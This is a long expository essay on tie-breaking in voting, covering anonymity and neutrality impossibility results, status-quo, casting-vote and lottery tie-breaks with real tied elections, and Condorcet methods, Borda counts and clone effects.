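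"Most equitable" refers only to anonymity and neutrality, as Xia acknowledges, and a rule can satisfy both without choosing sensibly. Suppose that two of four voters rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, C, A. A and B tie under plurality. No relabelling that moves an option leaves this profile unchanged, so a rule can break the tie without violating either condition. It could pick the tied option with fewer last places, B, or the one with more, A, and either method would treat voters and options equally. Xia's own tie-breaking method compares the tallies that different relabellings would produce, finds the tally that comes first in a fixed order, and picks the tied option whose new label comes first. Here it picks A, which half the voters rank last, over B, which no voter ranks last.

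Problematic profiles can be very rare when there are three or more options. In *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, Xia calculates how quickly the chance that even the best rule must violate anonymity or neutrality shrinks as the number of voters grows. With three options, every rule must violate one of the two only if the profile is unchanged when A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A. The rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must then be equally common, and so must ACB, BAC and CBA, which makes four separate equalities. If rankings are uniformly random, the chance of each equality shrinks like 1/√n, and the chance of all four shrinks like 1/n². For 99 voters the chance of all four is about 1 in 11,000. For 100 voters it is zero, because 100 is not divisible by 3. With four options there are twelve equalities, and the chance shrinks like 1/n⁶.

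By contrast, if a scoring rule such as Borda breaks ties by a fixed order of the options or by one voter's ranking, the chance of a violation shrinks only like 1/√n, about as slowly as the chance of a tie. Xia also shows that when voters have different probability distributions, the chance of an unavoidable violation shrinks exponentially if no mixture of the permitted distributions is symmetric enough to move every option.

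These results don't help with two options, where every exact tie is a problem and 100 voters tie about 8% of the time in the coin-toss model. The figures also include rules that are not efficient. For example, the rule that always works for 100 voters and three options sometimes has to choose the option that everyone ranks last. The calculations also assume that each voter's ranking is partly random and independent of the others, which may not be true of disciplined blocs.

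### What the ballots settle and what they leave open

In the May 2026 preprint *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys applies this reasoning to anything people rank, including chess players, football teams and the nodes of a network. The input is a set of standings that may contain ties, plus any other data the rule may use. In an election, the standings might be Borda scores and the other data the tally of ballots. A strict tie-breaker turns this input into a complete ranking without reversing any order the standings already settle. Feys calls the equal treatment of contestants "anonymity", but when the contestants are options in a vote, this is neutrality. Voters are already treated alike because the rule uses only the tally of ballots.

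The first of the preprint's three theorems is that no strict tie-breaker can treat all contestants equally if even one possible input has a symmetry that turns one contestant into another. The symmetry leaves the input unchanged, so equal treatment would require the ranking to stay the same too. Suppose the ranking puts A above B and the symmetry turns A into B. Then B must be above whatever B turns into, and so on, until the chain returns to A and puts A above itself.

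Feys describes this result as sharper than the earlier ones because it does not depend on the numbers of voters and options. But the difference comes largely from the choice of inputs. Feys's voting example allows tallies of every size, including an election with no votes, which Feys uses to show that a symmetric input exists. If the inputs are limited to five voters' complete rankings of three options, no input is symmetric and the impossibility does not apply, as Bubboloni and Gori's condition implies. Feys also gives the no-common-factor condition as Moulin's result without mentioning efficiency. Stated that way, the condition would wrongly exclude the rules that exist for four voters and three options.

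The second theorem concerns rules that may leave ties. Such a rule sorts the contestants into blocks, and those in the same block remain tied. Feys's first axiom requires two contestants to be in the same block if some symmetry turns one into the other, and the second requires them to be in different blocks if none does. Together, the axioms determine which contestants are tied, so only one rule satisfies both. The theorem is useful mainly because it identifies exactly which ties a rule cannot break if it treats the contestants equally.

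If 50 voters rank the options A, B, C and another 50 rank them C, B, A, each option gets 100 points under Borda. Swapping A and C leaves the number of voters with each ranking unchanged, so a rule that satisfies anonymity and neutrality must treat A and C alike. Such a rule can still pick B as the single winner, but it can't produce a complete ranking without ties, because that would require putting A above C or C above A.

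The third theorem splits a strict tie-breaker into the blocks, which the input determines, and a "completion", which Feys regards as arbitrary. The completion orders the members within each block and orders any blocks whose members are tied in the standings. Every combination of these choices gives a different tie-breaker. The Borda example has four possible rankings, because A and C can go in either order and B can go above or below both.

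The theorem covers only tie-breakers that never place an outsider between two members of a block. Feys considers this restriction natural, but it excludes ABC and CBA, the only rankings any of the 100 voters holds. It also excludes breaking ties alphabetically, which gives ABC here, although Feys mentions alphabetical order as an example of a completion.

The arbitrary part is also less arbitrary than its name suggests. In one of Feys's examples, eight voters rank four options, and two voters hold each of the rankings ABCD, BACD, ABDC and BADC. If the standings treat all four options as tied, the blocks are A with B and C with D, which leaves eight possible completions. Feys considers none of them better justified than the others. Yet all eight voters prefer both A and B to both C and D, so Pareto efficiency would exclude the four completions that put C and D first. The ballots give good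 grounds for ordering the two blocks, but none for ordering A and B.

In the village split 50–50 between two sites, A and B form a single block, so the ballots leave the whole choice open. Feys lists four ways to proceed then: accept the tie, treat the contestants unequally, choose at random, or use information from outside the original data.

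## Ways of breaking a tie and the reasons for each

If the village split 50–50 over its firehouse must choose a site, it needs something besides the tally. *On Law's Tiebreakers* (Samaha 2010) defines a tiebreaker as a "lexically inferior" decision rule, meaning it applies only when the main rule has not settled the matter. A 51–49 vote for site A therefore stands, whatever the tiebreaker would have picked. With 100 voters and two options, every tiebreaker must either use chance or give up anonymity, neutrality or the guarantee of a single winner.

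### Keeping the status quo or following a fixed order

The simplest way to break a tie is to leave things as they are. This requires a status quo that everyone can identify. It also gives up neutrality, because the existing option needs only half the votes to win, and its supporters know this before the vote.

Appeal courts often let the lower court's judgment stand when they tie. In May 2025 the Supreme Court of the United States did this in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025), affirming the judgment "by an equally divided Court". One of the nine justices, Amy Coney Barrett, took no part. As the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court deadlocked on Oklahoma Catholic charter school funding case* reports, the 4–4 split left in place an Oklahoma ruling that had blocked the country's first taxpayer-funded religious charter school. The justices gave no reasons and did not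 disclose who voted which way. If the Oklahoma court had ruled for the school, a 4–4 split would have let it open. Such an affirmance ends the case but sets no precedent, so the question can return to a full court.

The case also shows that the status quo can be disputed. The Supreme Court let the latest judgment stand, but a state board had approved the school before that judgment. A rule that restored the position before the lawsuit would have produced the opposite result.

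A fixed order is a ranking of the options that someone sets before the vote, such as alphabetical order, and the tied option that ranks highest wins. Keeping the status quo is a fixed order with the existing option first. Bubboloni and Gori (2020), in *Breaking ties in collective decision-making*, point out that a fixed order makes a rule lose its neutrality. A fixed order works for any number of options and takes no effort on the day of the vote, but whoever writes the list gains from it. Even alphabetical order helps the same people every time, since Adams beats Young in every tie.

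Bubboloni and Gori also describe a milder version, which ranks classes of options and treats the options within each class alike. Their example is a committee that gives female job candidates an advantage over male ones. Suppose nine members rank four candidates. No anonymous and neutral rule can always produce a complete ranking without ties, because 9 and 4! = 24 have the common factor 3. If the committee puts two candidates in a favoured class and the other two in a second class, only 2! × 2! = 4 relabellings matter instead of 24. Since 9 and 4 have no common factor, a rule can always avoid ties while still treating all nine members alike.

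### Giving one voter the last word

A chair's casting vote gives up anonymity instead of neutrality. It requires a chair whose authority both sides accept, and it benefits whichever side the chair agrees with. The US vice president, for example, votes in the Senate only to break ties. Under the Alabama Statutes' *Tie votes*, the chair of a party's executive committee settles a tied primary, and under their *Tie vote*, the governor decides between presidential electors with equal votes. Voters can often guess how these people will choose, so part of the contest moves to the earlier choice of chair or governor.

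A casting vote gives a lot of power to a chair who also votes as an ordinary member. Suppose that everyone in a group of 100, including the chair, votes by coin toss. An ordinary member's vote changes the result about 8% of the time. The chair's vote changes it about 16% of the time, because the chair decides the result whenever the other 99 split 50–49 in either direction. The chair therefore has roughly twice the power of an ordinary member, even though an exact tie occurs in only one vote in twelve.

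Some chairs give up this power by convention. The Speaker of the British House of Commons breaks a tie by voting to allow further debate or, if the decision is final, to leave the law unchanged, so the casting vote again works as a rule for the status quo.

Another method is to draw one ballot at random and follow that voter's ranking of the tied options. This requires complete ballots and a fair draw. Each voter has the same chance of deciding the outcome, so the method treats voters and options equally in its probabilities, though not in the final result. With a 50–50 split between two options, it is the same as a coin toss.

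With more than two options, drawing a voter and drawing an option can give different odds. Freeman, Brill and Conitzer (2015), in *General Tiebreaking Schemes for Computational Social Choice*, give an example in which four voters rank three options ABC, CBA, BAC and CAB. Each option gets 4 points under Borda. Drawing an option gives each a one-third chance, but drawing a voter gives C a one-half chance, because two of the four voters rank it first, and A and B a quarter each.

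Drawing a voter is also harder to exploit by adding options than an equal draw among the tied options. If A and B tie and A's supporters can bring a near-copy of A into the tie, an equal draw among the three gives their side two chances in three. Drawing a voter does not change the odds between the two sides, because A and its near-copy split the ballots of the same supporters.

### Drawing lots

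Drawing lots favours no voter and no option, so nobody gains from knowing about it in advance. However, it requires a random device that both sides trust, and the same ballots could produce a different winner on another day.

Public elections break ties by lot more often than one might expect. In November 2026, two candidates for the city commission of Atlantic Beach, Florida, received 3,162 votes each. NDTV's *Florida Woman Wins Election After Coin Toss, Beats Rival In 20-Second Showdown* describes a best-of-three coin toss in which each candidate called one of the first two tosses. Three tosses of a fair coin are no fairer than one, but sharing the calls offers some protection against a biased coin.

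Alabama settles tied county elections by lot, but Xia noticed that the rule did not cover three-way ties. After a 2022 amendment, the Code of Alabama's *How Tie Vote Decided* (2023) has the county's probate judge draw the lot instead of the sheriff, and another judge does so if the probate judge is a candidate or has openly campaigned in that election. The amendment did not add three-way ties, and the version in the Alabama Statutes' *How Tie Vote Decided* (2026) still mentions only "the two highest candidates".

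The omission could matter because officials could extend a two-way draw to three candidates in more than one way. Drawing one of three names from a hat gives each candidate one chance in three. Drawing between two candidates, and then between the winner and the third, gives the third candidate one chance in two and the others one in four each. Michigan Election Law's *Tie vote; determination of election by lot, procedure; drawing for state legislature* (1954) has better wording, providing for a draw among "2 or more persons".

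The timing of the draw matters too. In the 2026 election for mayor of Spring Lake Park, Minnesota, Robert Nelson and Halyn Roth received 1,401 votes each. CBS News' *Tied Spring Lake Park mayoral race decided by random drawing* (2026) reports that a council member drew Nelson's name from a bag and that Roth asked for a recount. The draw then served as a fixed tie-breaking order with Nelson first, so Roth could win only by finishing the recount ahead.

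Roth took the lead when the city council, acting as the canvassing board, voted three to one to uphold Roth's challenge to one ballot. CBS News' *Spring Lake Park mayoral election overturned after ballot challenge and recount* (2026) gives the new totals as 1,403 to 1,402. Nelson went to court to have the ballot restored. According to FOX 9's *Spring Lake Park mayor race*, Nelson argued that this would bring back the tie and that the earlier draw should then decide it. A judge dismissed the case over a missed mailing deadline without considering the ballot, and MPR News' *Judge dismisses legal challenge in Spring Lake Park mayor election* (2026) records Roth as the winner. If the city had waited to draw lots until the recount and any challenges were over, neither candidate would have had this advantage.

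### Using a second criterion or voting again

Some rules break a tie by comparing the tied options on a second criterion. Football leagues use goal difference when teams have equal points, and in French parliamentary elections the older candidate wins a tie. A criterion based on the ballots can preserve anonymity and neutrality, but then it cannot guarantee a winner. In the village, for example, any count of the ballots that treats A and B alike will tie again. Information from outside the ballots, such as age, can break the tie, but voters may see no reason why it should count.

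Samaha discusses the trade-offs between breaking ties by random factors, by morally relevant ones, and by ones already counted in the decision. Breaking a Borda tie by the most first places counts those places twice, because they have already contributed to the points. In the four-voter example, this criterion picks C, which has two first places. But C also has two last places, so breaking the tie by the fewest last places eliminates C and leaves A and B tied. Both criteria are reasonable, so the group has to fix one in advance, or anyone who can choose between them after seeing the ballots can decide whether C wins.

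A new vote preserves equal treatment but does not guarantee a result. It also takes time and money, and it breaks the tie only if some voters change their minds or some people vote who did not vote before. Nelson wanted a runoff in Spring Lake Park, but the city administrator said it would cost $30,000, or nearly $11 for each vote in the race. If about 2,800 people voted again and each decided by tossing a coin, the chance of another tie would be about 1.5%. In an evenly split committee of 100 people with firm opinions, the chance of another tie would be close to 100%.

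Some laws send the new vote to a different body. Under the Alabama Statutes' *Results of election of state officers; resolution of tie votes*, the legislature chooses when "two or more" candidates for certain state offices share the highest total. The US Constitution likewise required the House of Representatives to break the tie between Jefferson and Burr in the 1800 election. Each of the 16 states had one vote, and nine were needed to win. On the first 35 ballots, Jefferson had eight states and Burr had six. The delegations of Maryland and Vermont were evenly divided and so supported neither candidate, which left Jefferson one state short.

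Jefferson won on the 36th ballot, after some members of the opposing Federalist party abstained and let both divided states go to him. The Federalists had lost the election, but the outgoing House held the vote, and they had enough delegations there to prevent a result for a week. A new vote by another body favours whoever is strong in that body. The Twelfth Amendment removed the cause of this tie by having electors vote separately for president and vice president.

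### Why a rare tie-break affects how people vote

Groups often leave the tie-break vague because they don't expect to need it. Freeman and colleagues object that a strategic voter considers only the situations in which their own vote can change the result, namely exact ties and results one vote away from a tie. These situations may be very unlikely, but the voter's choice makes no difference in any others.

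Suppose that 99 of 100 people have voted under plurality, with 40 for A, 39 for B and 20 for C. The last voter likes C best, then B, then A. A sincere vote for C lets A win, while a vote for B produces a 40–40 tie. If B wins ties, the voter should vote for B. If A wins ties, switching to B achieves nothing. If the group breaks ties by drawing lots, switching gives B an even chance of winning. The tie-breaking rule therefore affects how the last voter should vote, even though a sincere vote would not produce a tie.

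With two options, nobody has a reason to vote for the one they like less, but the tie-break rule still affects when a vote changes the result. If site A wins ties, voting for A instead of B changes the result only when the other 99 villagers split 49–50 against A. If B wins ties, it does so only when they split 50–49 in A's favour. If a lot decides ties, the vote raises A's chance of winning in both cases, but by only one half in each. When everyone else votes by coin toss, this vote raises A's chance of winning by about 8 percentage points under all three rules.

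Most people in a large electorate don't calculate like this, and many vote to express a view. The argument applies best to small committees and to parties that can direct blocs of votes.

Hiding the tie-break from voters often doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences, as Brandt, Saile and Stricker (2018) show in *Voting with Ties*. If voters know a tie-break that involves no chance, the rule has a single winner on every profile. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that with three or more options every anonymous and Pareto-efficient rule is manipulable, meaning that some voter can sometimes do better by misreporting. Brandt and colleagues let voters be indifferent between options and assume that the voters don't know how the chair who breaks ties ranks the options. They prove that every anonymous and Pareto-efficient rule is still manipulable, whether the chair or an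 even lottery breaks ties. Here Pareto efficiency has a stronger sense, ruling out any option if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

In a simple example, two voters choose among A, B and C. The first likes A best and the second likes A least, and both are indifferent between B and C. A rule that returns every efficient option returns all three, and an even lottery gives A one chance in three. If the first voter pretends to prefer B to C, then C is no longer efficient, because B now appears better for one voter and no worse for the other. The tie shrinks to A and B, and A's chance rises to one half. The false ballot can also help if an unknown chair breaks the tie. A chair who ranks the options C, A, B would pick C from the three but A from the two. Under any other ranking, the false ballot leaves the first voter no worse off.

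The general proof was much harder to find. With three voters and three options, there are about 3.3 × 10³⁸⁴ anonymous rules, so the researchers used a program that searches for contradictions in logical formulas. They then extracted a proof that uses 21 profiles and checked it with a second program.

### One tie-break for many voting rules

Freeman and colleagues wanted a tie-breaking method that works for many voting rules. They first had to decide which options to treat as tied when a tie occurs partway through a count. Under instant-runoff voting, the group repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Suppose three voters rank the options CBA, two rank them ABC and two rank them BAC. A and B tie for elimination with two first places each. Eliminating only one of them lets the other beat C by 4–3. Eliminating both makes C the winner, although four of the seven voters rank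 C last.

Eliminating both A and B also makes the result unstable. With a thousand copies of each voter, C would still win, but if one voter switched their first choice from A to B, only A would be eliminated and B would beat C by about a thousand votes. One solution is to follow every way of breaking the intermediate tie and treat all the resulting winners, here A and B, as tied. However, under some rules, including instant-runoff voting, finding all these winners can take an impractical amount of computation when there are many options.

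One proposed way to choose among tied options is to change the weight of each ballot very slightly at random and count again. Each voter's change is drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The method then shrinks all the changes until they are too small to let an option outside the tie win. In the four-voter Borda example, C wins about 40% of the time and A and B about 30% each. C does better because two voters rank it first and two rank it last, so its score moves more than the others when the weights change. C is also more likely than the others to come last, but that doesn't matter when the group needs only a winner.

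This is the only method of its type that treats voters and options alike and has four further properties. It changes the weight only of rankings that somebody submitted. Dividing the voters into groups and applying the method to each group separately makes no difference. Copying the whole electorate any number of times leaves the odds unchanged. The random changes have finite variance, which excludes distributions with too many extreme values. The first two of these four properties reduce the method to one random number per voter. Copying the electorate adds up many such numbers, and the sum of many independent numbers with finite variance approaches a normal distribution. The odds therefore stay the same for every number of copies only if the distribution was normal to begin with.

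The method also resists near-copies, which share the original option's chance of winning. But it does not suit every voting rule. Under Copeland, for example, tiny changes in weight don't reverse any of the majorities in a three-way cycle, so the tie remains. For the village, the method is a more complicated way of tossing a coin, since the random changes are equally likely to favour A's 50 supporters or B's. It is most useful when the ballots contain information that an equal draw would ignore.

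### Arguments about the status quo and supermajorities

Three arguments for keeping the status quo in a tie are based on the drawbacks of change. People may have relied on the existing arrangement, for instance by buying a house near the present firehouse. Moving the firehouse takes money and effort even if the new site is no worse. And if the change can't be undone, waiting gives people a chance to learn more and choose later.

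All three depend on the circumstances. They don't apply if the village has no firehouse yet, because neither site is the status quo. Reliance counts for less if people knew the arrangement was temporary. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when a family's house burns down while the village waits.

People can also mistake familiarity for a reason. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found in experiments that people chose an option more often when it was presented as the existing one. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for such bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Similarly, a villager who defends the firehouse's present site could ask whether they would want to move it there if it already stood at the other site. If they would not want to move it in either direction, their defence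 should rest on reliance or the cost of moving, not on the merits of the site.

The main argument against favouring the status quo is that it rewards whoever frames the motion. If the village votes on "build at site A", the motion fails on a 50–50 vote. "Build at site B" fails the same way, so the village gets no firehouse, even if every villager prefers either site to none. But if the council first adopts a plan for site A and then invites amendments, a motion to move the project to B fails on a 50–50 vote and A wins. The villagers' preferences are the same in each case, and a neutral tie-break would not reward this kind of drafting.

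Supermajority rules give the status quo a larger advantage than winning ties does. In a group of 100, change needs 51 votes if the status quo wins ties. If change needs 67 votes, the status quo wins even at 66–34. The rule is still anonymous and always gives a single answer, but it departs further from neutrality. One vote can still decide the result, but this now happens when the other 99 people split 66–33 in favor of change.

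The cost argument gives a rough idea of how large the advantage should be. Suppose 100 people vote on a change that benefits each supporter by 1 unit, harms each opponent by 1 unit and costs T units to carry out. The change does more good than harm only if supporters outnumber opponents by more than T. Any cost, however small, settles an exact tie against the change, and a cost of 10 units would justify a quota of 56 votes. A quota of 67 would need a cost of at least 32 units, nearly a third of the total that the voters have at stake. Some changes cost that much, but a fixed quota also applies to changes that cost far less.

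Defenders of supermajorities usually give other reasons, such as stable laws and protection for minorities. Stability is valuable in a constitution, and amending the US Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. The argument about minorities is weaker. A supermajority rule protects the minority that prefers the status quo, which may not be the one that needs protection. A minority that suffers under an existing law needs 67 votes out of 100 to repeal it instead of 51. The rule is especially hard to defend if the law passed by 51–49 before the supermajority rule took effect.

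### Arguments about drawing lots

The moral argument for drawing lots is that people with equal claims should have equal chances. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagines a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance of survival. Most philosophers reject this conclusion because they think saving more people is better. But someone who rejects it can still support tossing a coin when the numbers are equal.

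John Broome's *Fairness* (1990) explains why a coin toss might be fair as well as convenient. On his account, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something they cannot share, one must go without, but a lottery gives each an equal chance of getting it. That chance is only a partial substitute for the thing itself, but it is more than the loser would get from a fixed order.

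It is less clear that a vote for site A expresses a claim in Broome's sense, something owed to the voter. Villagers who need faster emergency care may have such a claim, but those who just like the look of a site probably don't. If everyone is indifferent, there are no competing claims, and the easiest tie-breaking method will do. The argument is strongest when voters want opposing things and both sides have comparable interests at stake.

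Peter Stone's *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) defends lotteries on the different ground that they keep all reasons out of the decision, including bad ones such as bribery, favouritism and prejudice. This is valuable when no good reason is left to choose between the options, because any reason that could still influence a chair would be a bad one. Since a lottery also keeps out good reasons, a group should not draw lots while it still has some to consider.

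The usual objection to drawing lots is that the losing side gets no reason for the result. Nelson, who had just won the draw in Spring Lake Park, called it "something from the 1800s", while Roth thought it as fair as it could be. A defender of lots can reply that the losers have a reason to accept the procedure because it gave them the same chance as the winners. Breaking a tie by alphabetical order or a 4–4 affirmance doesn't involve a judgment on the merits either, and it doesn't give the two sides equal chances.

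The objection has more force in court. Samaha's *Randomization in Adjudication* (2009) observes that few kinds of judicial misconduct are as serious as settling a case by coin toss, though judges accept lotteries elsewhere, for example in military drafts. One explanation is that litigants are entitled to a judgment about which side is right in law. A 4–4 split among judges doesn't show that the two sides have equally good cases. Affirming the lower court's decision at least leaves the parties with one reached by argument. The villagers' situation differs if they agree on all the facts about the two sites and simply want different things, because there may be nothing left for argument to settle.

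## Majority comparisons and point scores with three or more options

The village's vote between sites A and B produced a single margin of zero. Adding a third site, C, gives three pairs of options to compare, and m options give m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The usual first step is to put all the margins in a table and look for a Condorcet winner. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

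The table below gives three profiles for 100 villagers in which there is none. A positive margin means that more villagers prefer the option named first. An option is unbeaten if no majority prefers another option to it.

| Ballots | A over B | B over C | A over C | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ACB, 40 BAC, 10 CBA | 0 | −20 | 80 | A |
| 50 ABC, 50 BAC | 0 | 100 | 100 | A and B |
| 34 ABC, 33 BCA, 33 CAB | 34 | 34 | −32 | None |

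With the ballots in the top row, A is not a Condorcet winner because of the zero margin, but it is the only unbeaten option and an easy choice. Whether Copeland's rule picks A alone depends on how the rule is defined. If it counts only wins, A and C tie with one each. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Split Cycle*, define the score as wins minus losses, which puts A ahead of C by 1 to 0.

The middle row is the original dispute with an unpopular third site added. Neither A nor B loses to any other option, and the comparisons with the third site don't help choose between them. The bottom row is the earlier 100-person cycle, in which every option loses to another by at least 32 votes.

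### The three-voter cycle and Arrow's theorem

When three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Rotating the labels leaves the tally unchanged. Feys points out that the options are therefore interchangeable, even though every majority is strict. A rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally has to return all three.

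Voting on two options at a time produces a single winner, but the winner depends on the order. If A faces B and the winner faces C, then C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. The method called maximal lotteries instead picks the winner at random, here giving each option a one-in-three chance.

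Exact symmetry like this is rare in a large electorate, but the difficulty does not depend on it. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two voters, no procedure for turning a profile into a group ranking can meet all four of the following conditions, even if the ranking may contain ties. The procedure must work for every profile. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must rank A above B. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how each voter ranks those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Finally, there must be no dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.

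A standard proof also uses the three rankings of the cycle. A set of voters is decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever everyone in the set does. By the second condition, the whole electorate is decisive. Suppose any decisive set is split in two, with one part ranking the options ABC, the other CAB, and everyone outside the set BCA. The whole set prefers A to B, so the group must rank A above B. If the group also ranks A above C, it agrees with the ABC voters against everyone else. If it doesn't, C is at least level with A and therefore above B, so the group agrees with the CAB voters against everyone else. By independence, the same part prevails on that pair however voters rank the third option, and a short further argument extends this to every pair. One of the two parts is therefore decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive voter,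 who is a dictator.

Arrow's conditions do not include neutrality, require much less than anonymity and allow ties in the result. Yet no rule satisfies them all for 101 voters and three options, even though an anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists for those numbers. The conflict can arise when no pair of options is tied, so a tie-breaker can't remove it. The remaining rules in this section give up independence, except the median rule at the end, which avoids the conflict by restricting the preferences people may have.

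### A near-tied cycle under five rules

Suppose 101 villagers rank the three sites as follows: 17 ABC, 15 ACB, 16 BAC, 19 BCA, 19 CAB and 15 CBA. A beats B by 51–50, B beats C by 52–49, and C beats A by 53–48. The margins are 1, 3 and 5.

Copeland's rule ties all three sites, as it does in any three-way cycle, because it ignores the sizes of the margins. Four other rules use those sizes to narrow or break the tie.

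Maximin, also called minimax, picks the option whose worst loss is smallest. A's worst loss is by 5 votes, C's by 3 and B's by 1, so B wins.

Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. It keeps C over A and then B over C. Adding A over B would complete a cycle, so the rule drops that majority and ranks the options B, C, A.

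The Schulze method compares paths, which are chains of majorities, and defines a path's strength as its smallest margin. B's path to A runs through C with margins of 3 and 5, so its strength is 3. A's only path to B is the direct one, with strength 1, so B comes out ahead of A. B also has a direct path to C with strength 3, while C's path to B runs through A and has strength 1, so B comes out ahead of C as well.

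Split Cycle, which Holliday and Pacuit propose, discards the majority with the smallest margin in every cycle. Each remaining majority counts as a defeat, and the undefeated options win. Here the rule discards A's one-vote majority over B, which leaves B undefeated.

With three options in a cycle and three different margins, these four rules always agree, because each in effect overrides the smallest majority. But a different majority can easily become the smallest. Suppose one of the 15 villagers who ranked the sites CBA switches to CAB. A now beats B by 3, the same margin by which B beats C, and all four rules tie B with C. Under ranked pairs, for example, the result depends on which of the two equal majorities comes first. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, accepts the winner from either order. If a second villager makes the same switch, A beats B by 5, B's majority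 over C becomes the smallest, and C wins under all four rules.

Nobody has changed their mind about B and C, and B still beats C by 52–49. The choice between B and C has changed only because two people moved A, and Arrow's independence condition forbids this kind of dependence. The two villagers also got their first choice elected by ranking B last, so they might have done it deliberately. If just one of the original ABC voters changes to BAC instead, B beats A by 51–50 and becomes the Condorcet winner, and even Copeland's rule picks it.

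### Where the rules disagree

With a fourth site, the rules can give different results. Suppose that among 101 villagers, A beats B by 1 vote and C by 5, B beats C by 11 and D by 9, C beats D by 7, and D beats A by 3. Holliday and Pacuit cite a theorem by Debord which implies that any such table of odd margins can be produced by some profile, and 101 voters are enough for this one.

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
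|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A and B | Each beats two of its three rivals |
| Maximin | B | B's worst loss is by 1 vote, and A's is by 3 |
| Ranked pairs | A | A over C and C over D rule out D over A, so nothing stands above A |
| Schulze | B | B's path to A through D has strength 3, and A's path to B has strength 1 |
| Split Cycle | A and B | A over B is the smallest margin in one cycle, and D over A in another |

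The village is almost evenly divided between A and B, so the winner depends on which reasonable rule it adopted and on very few ballots. If one villager moves B from just below A to just above it, B becomes the Condorcet winner. If two villagers who ranked B just above A reverse them, A wins under every rule in the table except Copeland's, which still ties the two.

Holliday and Pacuit argue for leaving such a tie in place. Under the Schulze method, B eliminates A even though more people prefer A to B, and they doubt that anyone could explain this to A's supporters. Under both Schulze and ranked pairs, adding voters who rank the winner first can make it lose, which cannot happen under Split Cycle or maximin.

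The drawback is that Split Cycle more often needs a separate tie-breaker, and its ties can be hard to break. When ranked pairs or the Schulze method returns several winners, one suitable extra ballot is always enough to make any of them the sole winner. Under Split Cycle, no single extra ballot could separate A and B in the example. Holliday and Pacuit see no reason why one ballot should always be enough. Their point is fair in principle, but the difference will matter to a committee that must decide today.

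Most practical experience so far is with the Schulze method. Debian, a software project, adopted it in 2003 by 144 votes to 16, and *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) reports that more than 200 organisations now use it. The paper also cites random simulations in which the method agreed with maximin in almost 99% of cases, so examples like the one above are unusual. Such examples require a cycle, which seems to be uncommon in real elections.

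### Plurality and Borda scores

Point scores avoid cycles because they give each option a number, and numbers can always be ranked. Plurality gives one point for each first place. Borda, with m options, gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0 for last. In the original three-site cycle, plurality gives B 35 points, C 34 and A 32, while Borda gives B and C 102 each and A 99. If one villager switches from CBA to CAB, the Borda scores become C 102, B 101 and A 100, making C the sole winner.

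Borda scores depend only on the table of margins. With n voters and m options, an option's score is half the total of n(m − 1) and its margins over all its rivals. B's margins in the cycle are −1 and 3, which gives (202 + 2)/2 = 102. Borda adds up the same margins that Condorcet methods compare one by one, so a large win over one rival can make up for a narrow loss to another.

Under the Borda count, a third option can reverse a majority decision between two others. Suppose that 51 villagers rank the sites ABC and 49 rank them BCA. A is the first choice of a majority and the Condorcet winner, yet B wins under Borda with 149 points to A's 102. If C, which is nobody's first choice, were not on the ballot, A would win 51–49. Supporters of Borda can reply that B is the better choice because nobody ranks it last, while 49 people rank A last. This assumes that a lower rank indicates stronger dislike,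 which rankings alone cannot confirm.

Plurality counts only first-place rankings, which produces worse results. If 34 people rank A first, 33 rank B first and 33 rank C first, A wins even if the other 66 all rank A last.

### Near-copies of an option

Adding a near-copy of one option can also break a 50–50 tie under Borda. Suppose someone proposes A′, which is site A with the firehouse entrance on a less convenientender street. Of the 100 villagers, 50 rank the options A, A′, B and 50 rank them B, A, A′. A and A′ are clones because every voter ranks them next to each other. Without A′, A and B tie with 50 points each. With A′, A gets 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150 points, B gets 50 × 2 = 100, and A′ gets 50. A now beats B, even though A′ is not a serious contender, since everyone prefers A to it.

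A has the advantage because the villagers agree that it is better than A′. If B's supporters ranked A′ above A instead, all three options would get 100 points. B's supporters could also nominate B′, a near-copy of B. If 50 people then rank the options A, A′, B, B′ and 50 rank them B, B′, A, A′, A and B tie again at 200 points each. Under Borda, the two sides of a divided group can therefore end up competing to nominate more options.

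Plurality voting disadvantages similar candidates because they split the vote. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Bush led Gore by 537 votes, and Gore would probably have won if Nader had withdrawn. Nader's candidacy had the same effect as a clone's, although he and Gore were not exact clones, since some voters would surely have ranked Bush between them.

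Tideman's condition of independence of clones rules out both effects. It requires that removing a clone not change whether any option outside the set of clones wins, or whether some member of the set wins. Copeland's rule violates the condition in the village, because A beats A′ and B beats no option. Maximin, ranked pairs, the Schulze method and Split Cycle all leave A and B tied.

Maximin can fail in a different case, when several similar options replace one. Suppose 51 of 101 villagers prefer site A to site B, so A wins. The council then replaces A on the ballot with three neighbouring plots at the same site. The same 51 people rank all three plots above B and the other 50 rank all three below it, so B loses to each plot by one vote. But if the plots form a cycle in which each loses to another by at least 3 votes, B has the smallest worst loss. Maximin then picks B, even though it loses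 every comparison and 51 people rank it last.

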